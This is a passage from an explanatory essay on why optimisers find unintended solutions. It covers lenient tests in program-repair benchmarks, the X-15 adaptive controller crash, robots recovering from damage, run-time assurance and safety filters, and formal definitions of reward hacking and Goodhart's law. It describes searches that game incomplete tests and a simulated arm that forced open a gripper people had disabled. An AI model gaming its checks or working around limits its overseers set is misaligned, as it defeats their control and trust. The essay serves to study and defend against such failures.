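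The figures could also be too low, because the detailed reviews covered only the problems that the filter had flagged. The February audit was even less suited to finding lenient tests, because it examined problems that a model often failed, and models tend to pass problems with lenient tests. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that tests reject good patches, since its own models lose points when this happens. But it also published evidence of lenient tests and memorised answers, both of which reflect poorly on its models' scores.

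### How well the remedies work

A computer can easily strengthen weak tests by generating more inputs, but it also needs the correct output for each. A common solution is to run the old program and treat its answers as correct. In the voucher example, the old program would give a price of £40 for a valid voucher, and the new test would rightly reject the deletion. But it would also give £40 for another expired voucher, and that test would reject the correct repair. Tests made this way protect features that already work, but they are of little use for checking whether the fault has been fixed.

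*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried two ways of adding generated tests on 224 faults in Java programs. The extra tests often changed which patch the system produced, but they were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. In the study by Smith and colleagues, the generated tests had correct answers, taken from the instructor's solution. Even so, patches selected with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches selected with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. KLEE's inputs covered the branches of a correct program, and wrong programs can have quite different branches.

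Differential testing looks for inputs on which two versions of a program behave differently. The versions can be the program before and after a patch, or two competing patches, and a person then decides which behaviour is right. For the voucher program, the test would only have to find one order with a valid voucher, and a shop employee could see that the new price was wrong. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) describes DiffTGen, a tool that generates tests to expose overfitting patches and can keep a repair system from accepting them. It also describes a filter that, in a set of 139 patches from five repair systems, blocked 56.3% of the incorrect patches and none of the correct ones.

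The results of human review depend heavily on what the reviewers are asked to do. In a 2012 experiment, developers answered maintenance questions about code that GenProg had patched. The results suggested that its patches were easier to maintain than human ones, but code can be very easy to maintain when a feature is missing. Qi and colleagues point out that the patches were wrong and that there is no sign that any of the developers noticed.

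Reviewers find many more defects when they look specifically for them, but they still miss some. Three engineers had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before the later audit found at least 82 with serious defects. The auditors could use 64 attempts by a model on each problem to see where correct patches were failing. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. To find such a test, a reviewer has to think of a wrong patch that would pass it, and failed attempts don't reveal the gap.

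## Controllers that adapt to faults while in use

An aircraft or robot that adapts to a fault during use has to try each change on the real machine, and it can evaluate the change only by what its sensors measure at that moment. A repair program, by contrast, can discard a bad patch before anyone runs it. One of the first controllers to adapt during use flew on the X-15, a rocket aircraft that NASA and US Air Force pilots tested from 1959 to 1968.

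### How the X-15 set its own gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the X-15's rocket could then take it to six times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet. In dense air, a small movement of the tail turned the aircraft sharply. At the top of a high flight, there was almost no air for the tail to push against, so small rockets had to turn the aircraft.

A controller for such a flight has to keep changing its gain, the number of degrees it moves the tail for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. Wobbles die out slowly if the gain is too low, but if it is too high, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the aircraft oscillates. This begins at the critical gain, which is higher when the tail has less effect. If a degree of tail movement has a tenth of the effect, the critical gain is roughly ten times as high.

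Engineers could have measured the air pressure and looked up a suitable gain in a table. Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which flew on the third X-15, did without air data. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that it raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly. It then adjusted the gain to keep this oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), reconstruct the rule as

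*y* = |filtered control signal| − *k*

The filter passes only the frequencies at which the loop would start to oscillate, and *k* is a fixed threshold. The controller lowers the gain when *y* is positive and raises it when *y* is negative.

The MH-96 therefore measured an oscillation that usually appears near the critical gain, not the gain itself, and other things could produce or hide the same signal. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Milton Thompson and James Welsh describe errors in both directions. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain some of the frequencies that the filter passes, so they could lower the gain unnecessarily. A large, slow signal could push the electronics to their limit and hide the oscillation. The controller then raised the gain past the critical value, and the loop became unstable.

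Slack in the mechanical linkage caused a similar error. As the aircraft fell back into denser air, the tail became more effective and the gain should have dropped. But the linkage had to move a certain distance before the tail moved, so until a disturbance took up the slack, there was no oscillation to detect and the gain stayed at its maximum.

The system still worked well on most of its 65 flights. Only two faults persisted, each in one axis. During re-entry, the system damped wobbles earlier than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft. In a simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not have controlled the aircraft unaided. In flight, it compensated for a tail surface that had half an inch of heat-resistant coating on only one side.

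### The flight of 15 November 1967

The third X-15 broke up on its 65th flight with the MH-96 adaptive flight controller, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to spark and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Management had not required anyone to test the experiment under flight conditions. According to Thompson and Welsh, the electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains below their critical values and slowed their return.

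The MH-96 also used the gain to decide when to bring in the small rockets, because a high gain normally meant thin air. A false drop in gain could therefore switch the rockets off at an altitude where the tail was useless. The engineers had found this problem during development and changed the logic to tolerate brief dips, but the noise on this flight lasted for minutes. Barshi and colleagues say the rockets worked intermittently and conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance.

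The aircraft had meanwhile begun to turn slowly to the right of its flight path. Adams switched to direct control of the rockets but did not correct the turn. His main attitude display had two modes, and his inputs suggest he was reading it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

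After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces from one end of their travel to the other at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

### What adaptation contributed to the crash

The two NASA accounts explain those 17 seconds somewhat differently. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a large demand in one axis could leave no movement for the other. According to NASA's 1971 report, this happened after the spin, and the aircraft's violent motion then continued undamped until it exceeded the structural limits. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive loads to the rapid oscillation of the tail itself. In both accounts, the adaptive system prevented a recovery that had already begun, though it did not cause the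 first fault.

NASA knew of the weakness from two earlier flights in which the X-15 had briefly become uncontrollable in roll. In one of them, the pitch gain was already far too high, so a modest pitch command with some roll was enough to start the loss of control. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first signs of malfunction.

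Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested a simpler explanation in simulation. They modeled the electrical disturbance as the right tail surface losing 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the gain system oscillated. Dydek adds in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007) that the aircraft had followed the planned path fairly well for about two minutes after the fault. The simulation did not reproduce Adams's excessive wing-rocking early in the flight or his recovery from the spin.

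They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same fault. One improvement is in how the new controller handles saturation, when a control surface can't move as far as commanded. If a controller commands 10 degrees of tail movement and the tail can provide only 6, raising the gain will not produce the other 4. The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from this limit and adapts only to the rest, so saturation cannot make it adapt wrongly, as it did the MH-96.

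Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with their controller. Their simulation cannot support such a strong conclusion. It assumed a weakened tail, whereas Thompson and Welsh's flight data show electrical noise acting on the gains, and the real disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation also did not include a misread display, and it replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller. It does show that the MH-96 could lose the aircraft after a severe fault and that a better adaptive rule could handle that fault.

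Successful adaptation can also hide a fault from the people who might act on it. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic parts of the MH-96 failed, partly because the gain adjusted itself to compensate. The controller also held the aircraft's attitude steady as it lost speed, which removed a familiar warning. Thompson and Welsh write that the aircraft felt completely solid until the pilot lost control.

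### Preparing a map of gaits

The MH-96 adapted by changing a few gains, but a robot that loses a leg may need an entirely different way of walking, and it has time to try only a few. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret published a method for this in *Nature* in 2015, after releasing an earlier version as *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). The method does most of its searching in simulation, before any damage occurs.

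The six-legged robot's gait had 36 parameters, which set the size and timing of the joint movements. An ordinary genetic algorithm searching for the fastest gait would gradually fill its population with variants of a single gait. If that gait needs all six legs, none of the variants will help a robot that has lost one.

Cully's group used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune had developed to keep many different solutions. It describes each gait by the share of time that each foot touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six feet, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, each with its own cell in a table. The algorithm works as follows:

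1. It generates some random gaits, simulates each one and measures its speed and foot contacts.
2. It stores each gait in the matching cell if the cell is empty or the new gait is faster than the one already there.
3. It picks a stored gait at random, mutates it, simulates the result and stores it by the same rule.

The third step repeats about 40 million times. A slow gait that hardly uses the left front leg stays in the map because it competes only with gaits that use the feet in the same way. After about two weeks of computing, the map contains roughly 13,000 gaits and their simulated speeds.

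### Choosing a few physical trials

When the robot slows down, it tests other gaits without trying to find out what has broken. It uses the simulated speeds as first guesses, walks for a few seconds with a promising gait and measures its actual speed. It then uses the difference to correct its predictions for similar gaits. A statistical model called a Gaussian process makes these corrections, and using such a model to choose each trial is called Bayesian optimisation.

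Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10. The shortfall is 0.20. Gait B, predicted at 0.29, uses the feet in almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gait C, predicted at 0.25, is very different from A and has a similarity of 0.1. Ignoring measurement noise, the new predictions are

B: 0.29 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.11

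C: 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.23

One trial has ruled out A and, very probably, similar gaits such as B, so the robot tries C next. When choosing a gait, it also somewhat favors those whose speed is still uncertain, since testing them is more informative. It stops testing when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any untested gait. If C reaches 0.22 and no untested gait is predicted to exceed 0.24, the robot keeps C.

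The group damaged the six-legged robot in five ways, including removing legs and cutting power to one. It also applied the method to a robotic arm with faulty joints. Like the walking robot, the arm found a way to compensate in less than two minutes, usually in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials. The search also found gaits for the undamaged walking robot that reached about 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for the gait its designers had given it.

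The map accounts for most of the method's success. When the researchers applied Bayesian optimisation directly to the 36 parameters, it found no working gaits. The physical trials correct for the reality gap as well as the damage, because the robot only compares predicted and actual speeds, whatever the cause of the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that methods based on such maps assume that the robot can recover without a diagnosis. Recovery still requires some of the stored gaits to suit the damaged body, which the method does not guarantee.

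### The elbow gait and two disabled arms

One cell of the map was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The researchers expected it to stay empty. Lehman and colleagues report that MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air. This gait qualified because the designers had measured contact only at the feet.

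Two arms in the same collection worked around a part that had stopped working. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find as many ways as possible for a simulated arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. But the search found movements that struck the box at the right angle to force the fingers apart, so that they closed around it. The arm could then carry the box to places that pushing would not have reached.

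David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to reach for targets with the other arm, a simulated OSCAR-6. In one experiment the main motor, which turned the arm towards distant targets, was completely disabled. The arm still reached them by turning slowly away from the target and then snapping back, which created enough momentum to swing the whole robot round.

### Resilience or the breach of a limit

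These results can be called resilience because the arms did their real task. The box arrived and the hand reached the target, so neither result was reward hacking. The working parts still had enough freedom of movement to do the job, and the search found a way to use it. Designers want this from a robot that breaks down on another planet or in a collapsed building, where it would be useless if it avoided every movement that normally depended on the failed part.

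However, people may have a reason for disabling a part, such as cracked gears in a gripper or a colleague about to reach between its fingers. An arm that then forces the gripper open violates the limit they set, even if it carries the box well. On a real arm, the impact could also strip the gears, which Ecarlat's simulation did not account for.

The search may be unable to distinguish a broken part from one disabled on purpose. In both cases, the controller sends a command to the part, the part does not respond, and the score falls until some other movement raises it. A search for ways to recover from damage is therefore also a search for ways around a disabled part. Whether the result is resilience or a breach depends on why the part is off, which cannot be determined from the robot's speed or the position of a box.

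Designers can supply the missing information by rejecting any trial in which the fingers move, provided that a sensor detects the movement. They can instead block the function itself, not just its usual cause. Factory technicians do this before working on a machine by cutting the power and fixing moving parts in place, because gravity or a spring could still move them. A pin through the gripper would have stopped the blow from opening it, but would also prevent useful recovery if the gripper had merely failed. Someone still has to decide which functions the robot may regain.

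### A second controller with a simpler job

Engineers can also place a limit outside the part that adapts. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which combines two controllers. An advanced controller normally runs the machine and may be too complicated to verify. The other is simple and well understood, and only has to keep the machine safe. A small program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

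It is difficult to decide when switching to the simple controller would be too late. Engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the machine within its limits, and the program has to switch before the machine leaves that region. For example, an early version of the X-15 with a lower rudder was uncontrollable at about Mach 3 and steep angles to the airflow unless a stability system damped its motion, so switching off that system in those conditions would have left the pilot unable to fly the aircraft. NASA later removed the rudder, which made the aircraft easier to control without the system.

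The arrangement lets engineers verify the simple controller and the switch without predicting everything the advanced controller might learn. The advanced controller also cannot change the switch, just as Eurisko's rules could not change the protected code that Lenat eventually added.

In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance, and ASTM International, a standards body, first published a standard for it in 2017. A system on the F-16 fighter that prevents collisions with the ground uses the same principle. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It responds the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or late to react. It protects only against the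 danger it calculates, so it would not prevent a collision with another aircraft.

### Safety filters and the braking distance

A safety filter intervenes more gradually. It receives every action that the main controller proposes and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest action that meets a safety condition. Many filters use a barrier function, written *h*, which is positive when the machine has some safety margin and zero at the edge. The filter allows only actions for which

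d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls with the margin and reaches zero at the edge. If the model is correct and the machine can always carry out an allowed action, it never crosses the edge.

For a car approaching an obstacle, a suitable margin is the distance left over after braking:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

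Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration that the brakes can achieve. At 10 metres per second, with an assumed deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At a distance of 18 metres, it has a margin of 8 metres. With *α* = 1 per second, the filter then requires braking of at least 1 m/s², even if the main controller commands acceleration. At 10 metres, the margin is zero and the filter requires the full 5 m/s².

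Now suppose the road is wet and full braking achieves only 3 m/s². The car needs 16.7 metres to stop, and the guarantee fails:

| True deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 10 m/s (m) | Speed after 10 m of full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 7.7 |

The mathematics is still correct, but it describes a car with better brakes. At 18 metres from the obstacle, the real car could only barely stop in time, and only by braking fully at once. The filter commands just a fifth of full braking because its model shows 8 metres to spare. If the main controller keeps commanding acceleration and the brakes always deliver 60% of the braking the filter commands, the filter brakes harder as the car gets closer, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

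An engineer could assume 3 m/s² from the start. The car would stop in time on this road but keep an unnecessary 6.7 metres of clearance on a dry one, and it would still be unsafe on ice. Alternatively, the filter could estimate the deceleration while the car is moving. That would let it respond to worn brakes or a wet road, but the limit would then depend on an adapting part that bad measurements can disrupt, as electrical noise disrupted the MH-96. One compromise is to let the estimate tighten the limit at any time but relax it only up to a fixed bound that engineers have verified.

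### Learned controllers under safety filters

The filter in the braking example can work with any main controller, including one that nobody can analyse. In 2025 Lizhi Yang, Blake Werner and colleagues described SHIELD, a filter for a humanoid robot whose walking controller came from reinforcement learning. They recorded how the real robot moved in response to walking commands, without modelling the controller's internals. They then trained a second model to predict how the robot would deviate from a simple description of its motion, and used the predictions to choose safe commands. The robot, a Unitree G1, avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors without retraining of its walking controller.

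SHIELD accounts for uncertainty in its predictions, so it guarantees a limit on the probability of a collision. This is more realistic for a walking robot than an absolute guarantee, but it still assumes that the recordings represent the robot in use. A damaged knee would change how the robot responds to commands, and the model would have learned its errors from recordings of an undamaged robot.

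A controller trained together with a filter can also come to rely on it. If the filter always brakes in time, a driving controller is not penalized for heading for obstacles at full speed, so selection does not act against the habit. In 2022, Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues compared ways of training simulated agents with run-time assurance and found that agents could become dependent on it. Such an agent may look safe in every test with the filter on but fail when the filter is missing or the filter's model is wrong.

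In another 2025 paper, *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence. They used a filter during training and changed the reward so that the controller scored better when its own proposals satisfied the barrier condition. The resulting controllers let the humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs with no filter running. This is good evidence that a controller can learn to respect a limit that a filter first enforced. Without the filter, however, the limit again depends on what the controller learned, and nothing outside the controller will correct it in situations its training did not cover.

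## Why selection finds unintended solutions

Many of the cases described so far come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, first released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2020. They used mailing lists to ask digital evolution researchers for stories, received 90, and chose 32, which cover the work of more than 50 people. They grouped the stories into four categories: scores that measured the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exploited, valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled biology. Most of the exploits fall into the first two categories.

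The collection is good evidence that exploits recur. Groups working years apart on lenses, robots, circuits and program repair all ran into them, and the researchers describe them first-hand. But the collection cannot show how often exploits occur, because researchers whose runs went as planned had no story to send in, and nobody counted those runs. Ordinary papers have the opposite bias, since researchers usually fix the problem and report only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected, but they leave the counting to a future survey.

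*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect reward functions for nine reinforcement learning settings. Training led to reward hacking in five of them. They designed these rewards to study the problem, so five in nine is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary projects. Even without a reliable rate, simple arithmetic explains why a selection loop so often returns an exploit when one exists.

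### When exploits outnumber genuine solutions

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, one in a million is a genuine solution, and both pass the test. A million random candidates will contain about 100 exploits and one genuine solution, so 99% of the candidates that pass are exploits. If the designers find and close 90% of the exploits, about ten remain alongside the one genuine solution, and exploits still make up 91% of the candidates that pass.

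| Exploits closed | Exploits left per genuine solution | Share of passes that are exploits | Candidates tested per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% | 9,900 |
| 90% | 10 | 91% | 91,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9% | 909,000 |

If the designers closed 90% of the exploits, ten out of eleven passing candidates would still use an exploit. But the search would take about nine times as long to find a candidate that passes, so they could easily conclude that the test is strict enough.

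These numbers are invented, but real ratios can be just as lopsided. Only five of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct, so about 95% of the patches that passed were wrong. Lehman and colleagues also describe an uneven ratio in a case where the test had no fault. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light. Evolution set the strength of the connections between two light sensors and two motors, and they wanted to see whether it would find a well-known design that steers smoothly towards the light. Many of the robots instead spun towards it in loops. Evolution found spinning because an extremely large part of the possible settings produces it, whereas the well-known design needs a delicate balance between the connections. Spinning was a valid solution, and it coped better with high speeds and differences between robots.

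A genetic algorithm breeds new candidates from those that score well, rather than drawing them at random. This helps it reach a genuine solution if partial solutions score progressively better, as they did in Thompson's tone experiment. It helps just as much with an exploit that improves in stages. A slightly taller body falls slightly further, so selection could make Sims's creatures tall in small steps. For most of the faults GenProg tried to repair, by contrast, a partial repair earned no credit, while a single deletion was often enough to pass.

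### Finite tests and many candidates

A faulty program can also pass a test by luck. A program that gives wrong answers on 5% of inputs has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of passing 100 independent tests. Someone who had written one program might accept that risk. A search that tries 10,000 such programs will find about 59 that pass, and it may return any of them.

More tests solve this surprisingly cheaply. Let *N* be the number of candidates and *e* the share of inputs on which a program must fail to count as faulty. The chance that any faulty program passes is at most δ if the number of tests is at least

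ln(*N*/δ) / −ln(1 − *e*)

For 10,000 candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk, this comes to 270 tests, and for a million candidates it comes to 360. If the search uses the results of earlier tests to breed new programs, *N* has to count every program it could have produced. About 6,800 tests would be enough even for the 10^150 possible controllers of the small game described earlier.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that their inputs are drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Designers often violate the second assumption without noticing. The voucher patch, for example, would have passed any number of tests that did not include a valid voucher.

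Sometimes a test can cover every possible input. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for a small logic problem and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. Lehman and colleagues report that he suspected an exploit and checked every case, but all the answers were correct. The solution needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

### The best of many scores

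The calculations so far treat each test as pass or fail, but many selection loops instead keep the candidate with the highest score. Suppose the score is the candidate's true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate with a high score then probably has both a high value and a positive error. On average, each contributes half of the score.

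For a large number of candidates *n*, the winner's expected score grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *n*). *Photons = Tokens*, a 2026 paper, gives this formula and states that the fraction of the gain that is genuine is ρ², the square of the correlation between score and value. Here ρ² is one half, so value keeps growing with *n*, but the gap between score and value grows too.

The last column of the table below uses a different kind of error. Of every 1,000 candidates, 999 have no error, and one exploits a flaw that adds a huge bonus to its score, though its true value is only average. The bonuses vary so widely that the candidate with the largest bonus always wins.

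| Candidates | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's value, normal error | Winner's value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 candidates, the chance that none has found the flaw is 90%, so the winner is usually very good. With 1,000, the chance is 37%. With 10,000, some candidate has almost certainly found it, and the winner is on average no better than a candidate picked at random.

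Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for a search that accepts only candidates above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error has a thin enough tail and value has no upper limit, their expected value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds only a very weak effect with normal errors. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the value, it finds a negative correlation between score and value among the top scores.

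Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. They used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the rewards were approximately normal. When they searched directly for text with extreme rewards, they found only modest rewards. This suggests that errors in these models are light-tailed. But the researchers observed only the total reward, not the error itself, and they warn that future sources of reward may behave differently.

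They also concede that the results on thresholds assume error and value are independent, which is probably not true in practice. If an exploit takes time or energy away from the real task, strong selection can push value below the average, not just back to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and defines several strengths of the effect.

The outcome also depends on how a search applies selection pressure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies choosing the best of *n* samples when rewards are sub-Weibull, a family of distributions that includes some heavy tails but excludes power laws. It concludes that choosing this way avoids the severe failure that Kwa and colleagues found in a common way of training language models. The rare huge errors in the table are more extreme than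 the sub-Weibull family allows.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

These results are versions of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when somebody tries to use it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which can occur together.

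Regressional Goodhart is the case of normal errors in the table, where selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. Another example is the walker that scored well on an easy stretch of terrain. Designers can correct for this by averaging over more tests or expecting the winner to do worse next time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it does not make selection useless.

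In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. For example, an anemometer may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Punch's carbon model failed in the same way when the search put every atom in one place. Averaging more tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the error was the same each time.

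Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on a measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes a pupil's grade has not taught the pupil anything. Similarly, the evolved program that deleted the answer files raised its score without solving the problem. The connection can also be indirect, as in an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but padding does not make an answer more informative, so a reward model could favour length without improving quality.

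Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Ofria's screen produced a similar conflict, because he wanted to remove faster replicators while natural selection favoured them. But the full adversarial case involves an agent that knows how the regulator will use the measure, and Avida's organisms had no such knowledge.

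### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues describe theirs as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two reward functions, usually the one designers want to maximise and the proxy they actually use. The pair is hackable if the two functions disagree about which of two controllers, A and B, is better:

*J*₁(A) < *J*₁(B) and *J*₂(A) > *J*₂(B)

Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. Ties do not count as disagreement.

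Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points). The owner prefers two clean rooms to one, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen. Each extra proxy point means one more of those two rooms is clean, which at least makes up for a dirty kitchen.

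That result depends on the robot either always or never cleaning a given room. Suppose it can also choose at random. Controller A cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans another room. Controller B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. A scores higher than B on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but has a lower true value (0.6 against 1.5), so the same proxy is now hackable.

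Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Suppose the set of possible controllers contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some controller along with every small variation in its action probabilities. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the controllers identically or at least one of them gives every controller the same reward. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the controller takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions rank the controllers differently, and neither gives them all the same reward, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

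The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It makes no assumption about how the environment responds. It also applies if designers consider only controllers that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only controllers that act almost predictably, because both sets still contain small variations in every direction.

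Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of controllers, but designers still have to find it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their theorem had left out. This condition fails only in the special case where the controllers' action frequencies all lie on one line.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the idea to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two controllers in the opposite order from reality, even when the reward function is correct. This is a formal version of the reality gap. As with rewards, exploitability is essentially unavoidable for sets of controllers that include small variations in every direction. Simulators are harder to make safe, because the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward for a finite set of controllers do not guarantee an unexploitable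 simulator. The paper's partial remedy is to ignore small disagreements and plan only a limited distance ahead, so the simulator's errors have less time to add up.

Training on a hackable pair does not necessarily produce a hack. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it also counts excellent controllers that the proxy undervalues. For example, a dishwashing score would give a robot no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability does not indicate whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial or harmful. A proxy that occasionally ranks two excellent controllers in the wrong order is also hackable.

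*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore starts from a baseline controller. A proxy qualifies only if it correlates with true reward under the baseline, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the baseline achieves. In one example, a traffic controller earns reward for average speed, which normally goes with short journeys. It is reward hacking if its journeys are worse than those of typical human drivers. This definition is closer to what most people mean by a harmful exploit, but whether a controller counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. In the example with rare huge errors, moving from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the score and lowers the value, so the pair is hackable. But the winner is still no worse than a random candidate, so if the baseline is a random candidate, this isn't reward hacking by this definition.

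### Incomplete tests

An exploit requires a gap in the test, a search that finds the gap and a system that can act on it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that an incomplete score does not by itself prove that hacking must occur. The danger comes from combining missing or mistaken information with an optimiser that can exploit it. Engineers could therefore work on the test, the search or the system, but they disagree about which is at fault.

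Many exploits disappeared when somebody changed the test, which suggests that the test was to blame. Sims let his creatures fall before he measured their speed, and Ellefsen's group shuffled the food and poison. Pan and colleagues' classification of reward errors shows where designers might look. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), it covers misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope. Setting a walker's penalty for torque too low would be misweighting. Checking an exit code instead of an image, as the libtiff tests did, is an ontological error, and scoring Whitley's oscillator over only one second is an error of scope.

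The remedy is to look for exploits and correct the score. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to examine design decisions as an adversary would. They report that in all the GenProg cases they describe, updating the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually worked and led to improved programs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies a more systematic approach that uses feedback to correct the proxy reward. Under the paper's assumptions, optimising the repaired proxy cannot give a lower true reward than the baseline.

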